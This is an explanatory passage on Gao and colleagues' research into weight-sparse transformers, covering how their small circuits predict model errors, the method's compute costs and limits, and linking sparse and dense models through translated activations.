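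Understanding a circuit can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. One model chooses closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The algorithm for finding these circuits isn't guaranteed to find the smallest ones, and Gao and colleagues had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand. The comparison therefore shows that their method finds much smaller circuits in sparse models, but doesn't prove that the smallest circuits differ in size by a factor of 16.

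A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

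Like a proper learner, this training method has to stay within a restricted class of models. It needs a lot of compute, partly because hardware handles dense matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones and partly because the training methods leave many neurons unused. This is not evidence of a computational-statistical gap, and no theorem shows that an interpretable model has to need this much compute.

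*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models each have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model to explain it, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.
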